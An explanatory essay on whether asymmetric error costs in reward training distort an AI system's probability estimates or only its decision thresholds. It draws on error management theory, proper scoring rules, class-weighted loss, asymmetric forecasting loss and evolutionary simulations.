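# Do lopsided error costs give trained AI systems miscalibrated beliefs?

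## Error management theory and what it would mean for an AI system

Error management theory comes from evolutionary psychology and tries to explain why people make some mistakes more readily than others. Someone judging under uncertainty can make a false positive, which is acting as if something is true when it is not, or a false negative, which is failing to act when it is true. If one of these errors is more harmful generation after generation, the theory holds that natural selection favours minds that lean towards the other. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from rewards and penalties is in a similar position, because its designers often penalise one kind of mistake more heavily than another. Such training might give the system false beliefs, leaving it overconfident in some matters and needlessly timid in others, or it might only teach the system to act carefully on beliefs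 that stay accurate.

The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed error management theory to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit. They argued that an ancestral man who wrongly inferred interest lost some time and effort, while one who missed real interest lost a chance to reproduce, so selection favoured guessing too high. They argued that for women judging commitment, guessing too high was the more harmful error, so selection favoured guessing too low. They compared the evolved mind to a fire alarm, which engineers design to go off too easily because missing a fire is far worse than a false alarm. Such a bias may increase the number of errors and still lower their total cost.

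Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, gave the theory a mathematical form, using the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy. They varied the loss from ignoring a real snake from 1 to 50 units and calculated how much evidence the animal should require before treating the thing as a snake. They measured evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sight if there is a snake divided by its probability if there is only a stick. When missing a snake means a loss of 10 units, the best cut-off is a ratio of 0.82, so the animal should move even when the sight fits a stick slightly better. Because snakes are rare, the probability of a snake at that cut-off is a little under 10%. If snakes are both rare and nearly harmless, the best rule instead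 favors staying put, even though the animal will then ignore some real snakes.

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". An animal that jumps away from a possible snake therefore counts as believing there is a snake, whatever probability it assigns to that. This definition is workable for animals, but it doesn't distinguish a false belief from a cautious action. McKay and Efferson have questioned whether the theory predicts false beliefs at all.

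### The decision threshold

Simple algebra shows how far a decision-maker should lean. Let p be the probability that the snake is there, cFP the cost of a false positive and cFN the cost of a false negative, and let correct choices cost nothing. Jumping is a mistake only if there is no snake, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Staying put is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × cFN. Jumping is at least as cheap whenever

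(1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN, which rearranges to p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio r = cFN / cFP and equals 1 / (1 + r). Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a missed snake is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

Suppose a walker hears 100 rustles in the grass, each with a 20% chance of being a snake, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while a missed snake does 9. Always jumping produces 80 errors and 80 units of harm, while never jumping produces only 20 errors but 180 units of harm. A walker who always jumps may still know that each rustle is probably the wind.

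The psychiatrist Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to panic in *The smoke detector principle*. If fleeing burns 100 calories and a lion attack is as bad as losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a noise came from a lion exceeds 1%. (In the notation above, the cost of a miss is the 9,900 calories that fleeing would have saved.) Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that holds only for noises right at the threshold, because more alarming noises are more likely to come from lions.

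Thresholds can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to software that helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual sequence of offers. For its main results, the paper assumes that wrongly diverting a kidney costs half as much as wrongly keeping it in sequence, which puts the threshold for keeping it at two-thirds.

### Calibration and how to measure it

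All of this takes p as given. To test whether lopsided error costs have distorted p itself, researchers need a standard for judging probabilities. The usual one is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather model, which is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days when it predicts a 70% chance of rain.

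The common summary figure is expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) computes it by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Researchers still report this measure more than any other, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), though its value can change with the number of bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

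Three hypothetical forecasters predict the weather over ten days. It rains on four of the five days with cloudy mornings and on one of the five with clear mornings.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given on cloudy days | Chance of rain given on clear days | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Anxious | 95% | 50% | 0.225 | 0.216 |

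The anxious forecaster shows what a belief distortion would look like. Its probabilities are always too high, as they might be if people complained about every soaking but never about carrying an umbrella needlessly. The constant forecaster gives the overall frequency of rain every day, so it has zero calibration error but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to relying on calibration alone in medicine. The anxious forecaster gets a better Brier score than the constant one because the anxious forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

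The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Some papers treat scores as rewards to maximise and others as losses to minimise; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes both conventions. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, alongside squared loss, but absolute loss is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Under absolute loss, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so she does best by exaggerating. Under squared loss the figures are 0.21 and 0.30, so she does better by stating 70%. A badly chosen score can thus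 produce overconfident statements even when the two errors have equal costs.

Overconfidence can also appear under a strictly proper rule. Neural networks are usually trained with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. In expectation, only the true probabilities minimise this loss. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that a 110-layer image classifier had much higher confidence than accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence. So miscalibration in an AI system is evidence for error management only if it can be connected to the costs of errors.

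### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Many such systems also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward that will follow a state or action. Rewards are often too rare to learn from. For example, a robot that earns 10 points for reaching a door may never reach it by luck, so its designers might add a small bonus for each step towards the door and a penalty for hitting the furniture. Adding bonuses or penalties to steer learning is called reward shaping, and it is one way unequal error costs can enter training.

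A common method for training language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining by saying "I don't know" earns 0. If a group of four contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is −0.25. The right answers are 1.25 above the average, the abstention is 0.25 above and the wrong answer is 2.75 below, so this update also favours abstention, though less strongly than right answers.

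The threshold formula applies here too. A wrong answer scores 3 points less than abstaining and a right answer scores 1 point more, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. A model that followed this rule would decline many questions that it would probably get right. It could decline them while estimating its chances accurately, or because training had lowered its estimates, and its abstention rate could be the same either way.

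### Action, stated probability and internal representation

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. For a $1,000 payment, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above a threshold of just under 4%. If a system estimates that probability at 5%, and 5% of such payments really are fraudulent, it should refuse the payment even though it correctly believes that the payment is 95% likely to be legitimate. A system that wrongly estimated the probability of fraud at 60% would also refuse, so this refusal alone would not show which estimate a system had made.

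The two systems would behave differently if the stakes changed. For a $50 payment, the threshold rises to about 23%, so the accurate system approves the payment while the distorted one still refuses it.

If a language model did this job, researchers could examine its action (approving or refusing a payment), its stated confidence (the probability of fraud it gives when asked), and its internal representation of the payment. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the payment, may carry information about how suspicious the payment is. Researchers can try to read that information with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. The three measures can disagree. Training that rewarded alarming reports could lead a model to write "40%" while its activations still separated honest payments from fraudulent ones as well as before. Or a model could write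 a realistic 5% but refuse payments as if the figure were 60%. A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

A decision bias favors some actions over others without requiring a false belief. A belief distortion is a change in a believed or stated probability caused by the stakes rather than by evidence. Elkan advises engineers to let the system learn probabilities from the data as they are and to bring in the costs only when computing the decision, which keeps the two separate. Training directly on reward doesn't guarantee this separation, because the costs shape whatever produces the action. Flores and colleagues point out that with a single fixed cost ratio, good decisions require only that the probabilities fall on the correct side of the threshold. For example, a system that handled only $1,000 payments could treat a 5% risk as 60% and a 1% risk as 3% without losing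 money by it.

### How far the analogy with natural selection goes

The argument for extending the theory to AI is that natural selection and reward training are alike. Both retain what scores well, and both reward a true belief only through its effects. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, expect biased inference under three conditions. The judgement must involve real uncertainty, it must have affected fitness repeatedly over evolutionary history, and the two errors must have differed in their total effect on fitness. If reward replaces fitness, a language model that loses 3 points for each wrong answer over thousands of questions meets all three.

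Reward training works differently from natural selection, however. In natural selection, organisms in a population vary, and the designs that leave more descendants spread. Reward training usually adjusts a single system using gradients, which measure how a small change in each of its parameters would alter the expected reward. If the same parameters are used both to estimate a probability and to choose an action, penalizing the action can also shift the estimate. Training may change only the threshold for acting if some parameters affect the choice but not the estimate.

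The source of the costs also differs. Haselton and Buss contrast the smoke alarm, whose designer decides which error is worse, with the evolved mind, where relative fitness determines this. A trained AI system resembles both, since people choose its rewards but not the internal mechanism that develops to earn them. And a language model usually reaches reinforcement learning after long training to predict text under the log loss, a strictly proper scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The lopsided rewards therefore act on probabilities already shaped by that rule.

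## When theory predicts biased beliefs and when only biased decisions

An agent with accurate probabilities can favour the less harmful error just by setting a low threshold for action. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, build their objection to error management theory on this point. They imagine George Clooney deciding which women to approach in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that he should approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being receptive. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will slap him. All his errors will be false positives even though his belief about the odds is accurate.

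If Clooney falsely believed that 60% of women were receptive, he would approach the same women and be slapped just as often. He would also make worse decisions wherever else he used the belief, such as whether to book a table for two. McKay and Efferson therefore argue that, as an account of behaviour, the theory reduces to expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which people choose the option with the best probability-weighted payoff. In their view, the novel claim is about beliefs that depart systematically from those of a Bayesian, someone who updates on evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, likewise distinguish errors in belief, which go beyond what the evidence justifies, from errors in choice.

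Even a modest difference in error costs can strongly bias decisions. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 3 lowers the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, while raising it from 9 to 19 lowers the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.05. A very lopsided record of errors is therefore weak evidence of a false belief.

Behaviour also doesn't show which belief is wrong. McKay and Efferson add two more beliefs to their model: how much worse a miss is than a slap, and how likely the costs are to differ on this occasion. On the red carpet at the Academy Awards, for example, a slap might be as bad as a miss. Raising any of the three beliefs makes Clooney bolder, and a rise in one can outweigh a fall in another. Similarly, a language model that abstains too often might underestimate its chance of being right, overestimate the penalty for a wrong answer, or wrongly suppose that a penalty applies.

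### Constraints as a reason for false beliefs

McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could evolve, but only if something prevents accurate ones. They discuss an animal that must prepare for an approaching object. Suppose the object will arrive in 10 seconds. An animal that knows this can be ready after 9 seconds and waste only 1. If its nervous system can only produce estimates that are off by 2 seconds, an estimate of 8 seconds wastes 2 seconds and an estimate of 12 gets the animal hit. The early estimate is better than the late one, but an accurate estimate with a safety margin is better than either.

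Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest several candidates for the missing constraint. They concede that an organism able to estimate costs and probabilities accurately could rely on "cautious-action policies", such as looking before crossing a road because it knows what a car could do to it, but they argue that real organisms often lack the information. An animal may not notice its own errors, let alone their effects on its survival years later, and combining many variables takes effort and introduces new mistakes. A standing belief that a car is coming might take less effort to maintain and be faster to use, or evolution might build it more easily from existing mechanisms. Selection can also keep a population at a slightly false belief if that belief helps at once and every route to a better system passes through forms that do worse.

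These are reasons why a distorted belief could evolve, but Johnson and colleagues do not measure how often any of them holds. They still conclude that error management biases should be the norm among animals, because the costs of two errors are almost never identical. That conclusion does not follow for beliefs, because unequal costs are enough to move the decision threshold but move the belief only when there is also a constraint.

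In the same journal issue, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, criticised recent explanations of overconfidence. They distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal, and they ask researchers to study how the constraints themselves evolve. Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, explains how this affects a model of animal contests that Johnson built with the political scientist James Fowler, in which overconfidence evolves. The model takes the animals' decision rule as given, so overconfidence adapts that rule to the environment. Marshall and colleagues would let the rule evolve too. Castellano explains that, for choices that are not contests against other strategists, the optimal rules then start from unbiased probabilities, though real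 brains may only approximate them. Whether a model predicts false beliefs can therefore depend on which parts of the mind the modeller allows to evolve.

Castellano's own model describes a female assessing a possible mate. She starts from a number that represents her prior belief and adds a quantity for each new piece of evidence. She accepts him if the total crosses an upper threshold and rejects him if it crosses a lower one. The costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting him set the thresholds. Raising the starting number has exactly the same effect on her choices as lowering both thresholds by the same amount.

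### When the threshold cannot move

The same equivalence shows how far a belief must bend if the threshold is stuck. Take a walker whose threshold is fixed at 0.5, although a cost ratio of nine makes 0.1 the best one. If p is the true probability of a snake, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the walker should jump whenever

p / (1 − p) ≥ 1/9.

Taking natural logarithms turns this into a condition on the log-odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.5 and negative below it:

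ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln 9 ≥ 0.

The walker's fixed rule is to jump when the believed log-odds are at least zero. This rule therefore gives the right behaviour if the walker adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the true log-odds, which multiplies the odds by nine. For example, a true probability of 0.3 has odds of 3/7, which become 27/7, so the walker believes the probability is 27/34, or about 0.79. The walker could reach this belief by starting with prior odds nine times too high and then updating correctly on all the evidence.

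| True probability of a snake | Distorted belief | Choice with distorted belief and threshold 0.5 | Choice with accurate belief and threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | Stay | Stay |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Jump | Jump |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | Jump | Jump |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | Jump | Jump |

Other distortions would also work if they kept the probabilities in order and moved 0.1 to 0.5. Adding a constant to the log-odds is the simplest because one number corrects every case. At these costs the distorted walker and the accurate one make identical choices and receive identical rewards, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them on this task, and the reward doesn't favor either. Which kind of system develops then depends on what training can most easily change.

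### Telling a moved threshold from a bent belief

Like the bank's two systems, the two walkers can act differently when the error costs change. If the snakes turn out to be nearly harmless, so that both errors are equally bad, the accurate walker will stay put at a 30% chance of a snake, but the distorted walker, who believes the chance is 79%, will still jump.

However, a change in costs is not enough by itself to identify a distorted belief, because a walker with accurate beliefs who kept the old threshold of 0.1 out of habit would jump too. Distortion can also cause errors while the costs are still nine to one. If the distorted walker learned to set thresholds properly under those costs, the walker would count them twice, once in the belief and once in the threshold, and would jump at any rustle with a true probability above 1/82, about 1.2%.

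A good test therefore has to vary the costs, hold the evidence constant and measure the probability separately from the action. Researchers could train otherwise identical systems at several cost ratios, including equal costs, and elicit each system's probabilities under a strictly proper scoring rule. They could also have the systems use those same probabilities in a new decision with different costs. If training has biased only their decisions, the systems will act differently but give similar probabilities. A belief distortion would shift the probabilities towards the less costly error, and that shift would also affect the new decision.

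The fixed-threshold argument predicts a bias in log-odds of about 1.1 at a cost ratio of 3 and 2.2 at a ratio of 9. Comparison with the equal-cost system is essential because neural networks can become overconfident for reasons unrelated to unequal costs.

McKay and Efferson ask for something similar in experiments with people. Many people expect streaks in random sequences, and some researchers treat this as an evolved bias. But when the sequence is equivalent to tosses of a fair coin, betting on streaks earns as much as any other strategy, so people may bet on streaks without believing in them. McKay and Efferson suggest telling participants that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. If the first two outcomes are hits, the chance of a third is 48/98, slightly under half. Someone with accurate beliefs would then bet on a miss, while someone who believed in streaks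 would bet on a hit and tend to lose money.

A more flexible distortion would be harder to detect. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people evolved an ability to bias their own beliefs in response to experience and what they learn from their culture. A mind that could adjust its beliefs after every change in costs would make the same choices as one that adjusted its decision threshold instead. Those choices would look sensible throughout, so only a separate measure of the mind's probabilities could reveal the distortion.

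### What makes distortion more likely

The clearest reason for a model's beliefs to become biased is a fixed rule that turns them into decisions. For example, a model might score messages for danger while a separate filter blocks everything scored above 0.5. If developers reward the model based on the filter's decisions and never adjust the filter, the model can respond to unequal costs only by changing its scores. Engineers can avoid this problem by following Elkan's advice to consider costs only when making the decision. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a machine-learning textbook, describes a way to do this with a separate table of error costs, which engineers can edit when the costs change without changing the network.

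Limited capacity can also favour distortion. A system that cannot represent the probabilities accurately will make some errors, and training on costs will push them towards the less serious kind. Castellano mentions that small brains may approximate a curved function with a straight line and so misrepresent the quantities involved. But capacity is a weak explanation when one cost ratio applies everywhere, because a threshold is a single number and takes no more room to store than a shift of ln 9. The explanation is stronger when a system meets many kinds of situation, each with its own stable costs. It might then save effort by learning how alarming each situation is, instead of separately tracking how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

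That shortcut works only while the costs stay fixed. A fixed cost ratio favours distortion because nothing penalises the system for mixing probability with cost. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. A frog that perceived very fresh and very salty pools as the same would lose nothing when choosing where to lay. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it will go hungry because it can't tell the very fresh pools from the very salty ones.

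Berke and colleagues tested the idea with genetic algorithms, simulations in which successful agents pass on their perceptual systems with some recombination and mutation. Earlier simulations with a single goal had favoured perceptions tuned to usefulness over accurate ones. In their simulations, the difference between the two kinds of perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. Their argument assumes that perception cannot change with the current goal, since a frog that perceived water one way when hungry and another way when laying eggs would not be under the same pressure to perceive it accurately. For AI training, their argument suggests that varied costs and tasks should protect accurate beliefs better than one penalty applied everywhere. Theorems about the world models of capable agents extend this idea.

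The most direct route to distorted probabilities is to pay for the report itself. When reward depends on an action, a system can respond to the costs by moving its threshold. When reward depends on the stated number, and the payment is not a proper scoring rule, only a change in the number can earn more. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, analyse a common example, in which engineers make errors on one class count more during training because that class is rare or because missing it is costly. Let q be the true probability that a patient has pneumonia, a the score the network reports, and w the weight on patients who have the disease. The expected weighted log loss is

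−w q ln a − (1 − w)(1 − q) ln(1 − a).

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the score with the lowest loss:

a / (1 − a) = [w / (1 − w)] × [q / (1 − q)].

A weight of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, so a true probability of 0.3 again becomes a score of 0.79. The formula is the same as the walker's, although here no threshold is involved. (Unequal punishment need not have this effect, since a scoring rule can punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally and still be proper.)

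Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labeled as pneumonia. They trained networks with weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 and averaged several models at each weight to reduce noise. Only the scores from equal weighting (0.5) were calibrated. Scores at the higher weights were increasingly inflated and closely followed the predicted curve. At a weight of 0.99, the formula turns a 2% chance of pneumonia into a score of about 67%.

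Caplin and colleagues recovered nearly calibrated scores by running the formula backwards, so the inflation had not destroyed the information. They describe the network as if it formed an accurate belief and then chose the report that minimised its loss. But their evidence comes from the scores, so it does not establish that the network computes an accurate probability before producing them. The correction also requires knowing the weights. A user who reads the raw score as a probability of disease will be badly misled, even if the network represents an accurate probability internally.

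### Forecasts under asymmetric loss

Similar ambiguities arise when the answer is a quantity. Suppose a baker must decide how many loaves to make. Each customer who leaves without bread costs the baker 9 units, and each unsold loaf costs 1. Statisticians call this pinball loss, which rises in proportion to the size of the error but at different rates on the two sides. One more loaf saves 9 units if demand exceeds the number already baked and wastes 1 unit if it does not. Baking more is worthwhile until the chance that demand does not exceed the number baked reaches 9 / (9 + 1), so the best number is the 90th percentile of demand.

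If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 loaves, the baker should make 90. The expected loss is then 45 units, compared with 125 for making 50, the average demand. As a prediction of sales, 90 would be too high on nine days out of ten. But the baker may know the distribution of demand perfectly, and could report it if asked for that instead of a single number.

The economist Hal Varian introduced another asymmetric loss, LINEX, in 1974. If e is the outcome minus the forecast and k is a positive constant, the loss is exp(ke) − ke − 1. It grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly in proportion to the error when the forecast is much too high. For a normally distributed outcome, the best forecast is the mean plus k/2 times the variance. If a river's height is normally distributed with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and k is 2, the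 best forecast is 3.25 metres. It rises to 4 metres if the standard deviation doubles. Under pinball loss that penalizes forecasting too low nine times as heavily as forecasting too high, the corresponding forecasts are about 3.64 and 4.28 metres. Under both losses, the best forecast approaches the mean as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

Economists have long argued over whether biased forecasts reflect irrationality or lopsided error costs. Many earlier studies assumed squared loss, under which a rational forecaster's errors should average zero and be unpredictable from anything the forecaster knew. Professional forecasters often failed that standard. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) re-examined predictions of US output growth by 108 forecasters who had each taken part in a survey for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them predicted too little growth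 on average. A standard test at the 5% level rejected unbiasedness for 29 of the 108, compared with about five rejections expected by chance alone.

Elliott and colleagues then gave each forecaster a loss that squares the error but weights overpredictions and underpredictions differently. They estimated the weights from the forecasts and ran the tests with seven sets of information that the forecasters could have used. For most of these sets, the number of rejections fell to about what would be expected by chance. With two of them, the test rejected rationality for only 7 and 5 forecasters. The weights did not have to be extreme, since typical estimates implied that predicting too much growth was at most a little over twice as bad as predicting too little.

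An economist who can choose the costs afterwards can make almost any constant bias look rational. To limit this, Elliott and colleagues test whether a single pair of costs for over- and underprediction can explain how a forecaster uses several pieces of information, such as past errors and recent growth. If each piece implies different costs, the forecaster has probably misused some of the information. But with so few forecasts per person, the test often misses real mistakes, so passing it is only weak evidence of rationality. Unequal costs can also mask irrationality. If a forecaster's misuse of information pushes predictions up while the costs push them down, the forecaster may look unbiased on a standard test.

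A smaller survey recorded where the forecasters worked. The estimated costs of errors in each direction were closer to equal for the six academics than for the 12 forecasters in industry and the 15 in banking. This fits the idea that lopsided error costs cause the bias, since academics usually have less to lose from an error in one direction, but the groups are too small to settle the question.

Elliott and colleagues also describe a simpler test for when the evaluator already knows the costs. The evaluator adjusts each error for its cost, then checks whether information available to the forecaster could have predicted the adjusted errors. Economists can seldom use this test, because surveys do not ask forecasters what their mistakes cost them. Researchers who train AI systems often can, because they choose the reward.

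## Evolutionary simulations and experiments with people

McKay and Efferson objected that lopsided costs can change choices without changing beliefs. Efferson and colleagues examined this with a model and an experiment that treat beliefs and choices separately. In their main example, a woman in a forest sees something long and thin that is either a snake or a stick. She starts with some probability that it is a snake, gets an ambiguous glimpse, updates by Bayes' rule and decides whether to tread carefully. She usually picks the action with the better expected payoff but sometimes errs. The next person sees her choice but not what she glimpsed, and learns from that choice, and so on down a long line of people.

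Error costs affect only the woman's choice, while a cognitive bias affects only her glimpses. Let q be the accuracy she attributes to those glimpses. A snake-like glimpse multiplies her odds of a snake by q / (1 − q), and a stick-like one divides them by the same factor. If q is 0.6 and she starts at a 33.3% chance of a snake, she moves up to 42.9% or down to 25%. If she is unbiased and looking at a stick, she gets a false snake-like glimpse 40% of the time, so her belief falls on average, to 32.1%. If she is biased, that probability is 1 − q + α, and she doesn't know it. When α is 0.1, half her glimpses of the stick are false and her average belief rises to 33.9%, even though she updates correctly on what she thinks she saw.

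In general, if the object is a stick, the average belief in a snake rises only when the current belief p satisfies

p < α / (2q − 1).

With q at 0.6, a bias (α) of 0.2 or more makes the average belief rise from any starting point. The woman then sees "snakes" around sticks at least as often as she would expect to see them around real snakes. With q at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the average belief rises only if it starts below one in eight. Efferson and colleagues treat 0.1 as the largest possible α when q is 0.9, but their definitions allow values up to 0.9. People who trust their evidence can therefore also be badly misled.

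The formula describes the average change from one step. Over many independent glimpses, a person will come to believe in whichever object most of them resemble, because one snake-like glimpse cancels one stick-like glimpse. With q at 0.6, she will become nearly certain of the stick if α is below 0.1 and nearly certain of the snake if it is above. Efferson and colleagues conclude that any bias stops beliefs from getting arbitrarily close to the truth. That is too strong for a person learning directly from her own glimpses when the bias is weak. But a bias only half as large as the formula implies is enough to mislead her permanently.

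The formula doesn't include the cost ratio. In simulated lines of 201 people, with cost ratios of 1, 2 and 5, beliefs moved consistently away from the truth only when the people had a strong bias (an α of 0.5). Unequal costs could make it common to treat sticks as snakes even where few people believed there was a snake. But the researchers built the bias into the model, so it doesn't show whether unequal costs would produce one.

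### Guessing colours for money

For the experiment, Efferson and colleagues recruited 670 people in Zurich, who made 3,365 guesses. In each round, one participant secretly rolled a die to set the correct colour, which was red with probability one-third and blue with probability two-thirds. The others guessed in turn, each after a private hint that was right 60% of the time. Under equal costs, a right guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. Under unequal costs, both amounts doubled when the correct colour was red, which gave a cost ratio of 2 and lowered the decision threshold for guessing red from one-half to one-third.

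A red hint raises the chance of red to 43%, and a blue hint lowers it to 25%. With equal costs, a participant who knew this and cared only about average earnings would always guess blue. With unequal costs, she would follow her hint and guess red about 47% of the time. Participants actually guessed red 16.9% of the time with equal costs and 58.8% with unequal costs. Changing the costs had the large effect that rational choice theory predicts, although people guessed red more often than it predicts in both conditions. They may have misjudged the probabilities, made random errors, copied each other or liked the bigger prize. The researchers recorded participants' guesses but not their probability estimates, so the data can't separate these explanations.

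The experiment also tested whether wording could trigger an evolved bias. Some psychologists think people are too ready to detect hidden agents because, for our ancestors, overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. Half of the conditions therefore described red outcomes as someone's actions. Participants read "We will punish you with a reduction" instead of "Your income falls", while the payoffs stayed the same. If the wording had activated such a bias, more people should have guessed red.

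The wording had no detectable effect. Among participants with equal costs who could not see each other's guesses, it raised red guesses by an estimated 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −21 to +6.5). Unequal costs raised them by about 41 points (95% interval 19 to 51). These results are compatible with a small effect of the wording, but not with one comparable to that of the costs. Efferson and colleagues accept that the wording may have failed to activate a real bias, though they mention another recent study that also found no evidence of excessive agent detection.

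When participants could see earlier guesses, the overall share of red guesses did not reliably change. But when costs were unequal, guesses within groups became more alike, with some groups drifting towards red and others towards blue.

### Evolving a bias in groups

Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, let a bias evolve instead of assuming one. Each simulated individual had to decide whether a danger, such as a predator, was present, which was true half of the time. The individual kept a running tally of evidence and decided "danger" if the tally reached an upper boundary or "safe" if it reached a lower one. It first gathered private evidence, then watched the others, whose decisions pulled its tally towards the majority. Three traits could evolve: where the tally started, how far apart the boundaries were and how strongly others' decisions pulled the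 tally. In each of 1,000 generations, the program repeatedly drew three individuals at random and copied the traits of the one with the highest payoff, with occasional mutations.

When misses and false alarms were equally bad, cooperative groups, in which everyone shared the average payoff, evolved an unbiased starting point. When a miss was up to four times as bad as a false alarm, lone individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a starting point closer to "danger", but large cooperative groups of up to 50 did not.

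The difference comes from copying. In almost every condition, individuals evolved to follow whoever decided first, usually the one with the strongest evidence. Large groups therefore detected most dangers without any bias. If all 50 members had started closer to "danger", one of them would often have crossed the boundary by chance, and the rest would have followed.

When individuals competed, with selection depending on each one's own payoff, stronger biases evolved at every group size. A biased individual avoids costly misses but gives the others worse information, so large competitive groups earned much less than large cooperative ones. The same cost ratio can thus favour a large bias or almost none, depending on how individual decisions combine and who bears the losses.

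The evolved starting point could be either a belief or a decision rule. Tump and colleagues treat the tally as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that individuals update in a Bayesian way, so the starting point looks like a prior belief. It also shifted in much the same way when they kept costs equal and made danger more common, where the shift would be an accurate prior. When danger is present half of the time, the same shift would be a false prior. But, as in Castellano's model of mate choice, raising the starting point affects choices in the same way as lowering both boundaries. Tump and colleagues always kept the boundaries at equal distances from zero, so only the starting point could favor one choice before any social information arrived. Its evolution therefore doesn't show that selection favors false beliefs over adjusted thresholds.

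### Approaching sounds

The first example in Haselton and Nettle's summary of their theory is judging when an approaching object will arrive. Jumping aside too early wastes a moment, while jumping too late can be fatal. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* (Silva, Lamas and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic experiments. In 1990 Schiff and Oldak showed people an approaching vehicle, hid the last part of its path and asked them to press a button when they thought it would reach them. People pressed 20% to 40% too early, and the error was larger when they only heard the vehicle. In 1993 Rosenblum and colleagues found that listeners responded before the car passed in 84% of trials.

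Pressing a button is an action, though, so a listener could estimate the arrival time correctly and still press early out of caution. The same ambiguity affects *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds* (Neuhoff, Long and Worthington, 2012), which found that less fit listeners responded earlier. A late start is riskier for slower people, so the result fits error management, but it would also fit an accurate estimate with a wider safety margin.

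Stated estimates are closer to beliefs. Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, played simulated moving sounds to people online and asked how fast the source was going. Among the 77 people analyzed in the first experiment, estimates averaged about 39 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 32 for receding ones. In the second, 200 people each heard sounds moving in only one direction, and the averages were about 36 and 28. The true speeds averaged about 45, so listeners underestimated both. Neuhoff notes that people usually underestimate speed when they put it into numbers, and relies only on the comparison between directions. This comparison supports a bias that depends on direction, but it doesn't show that people overestimate the danger.

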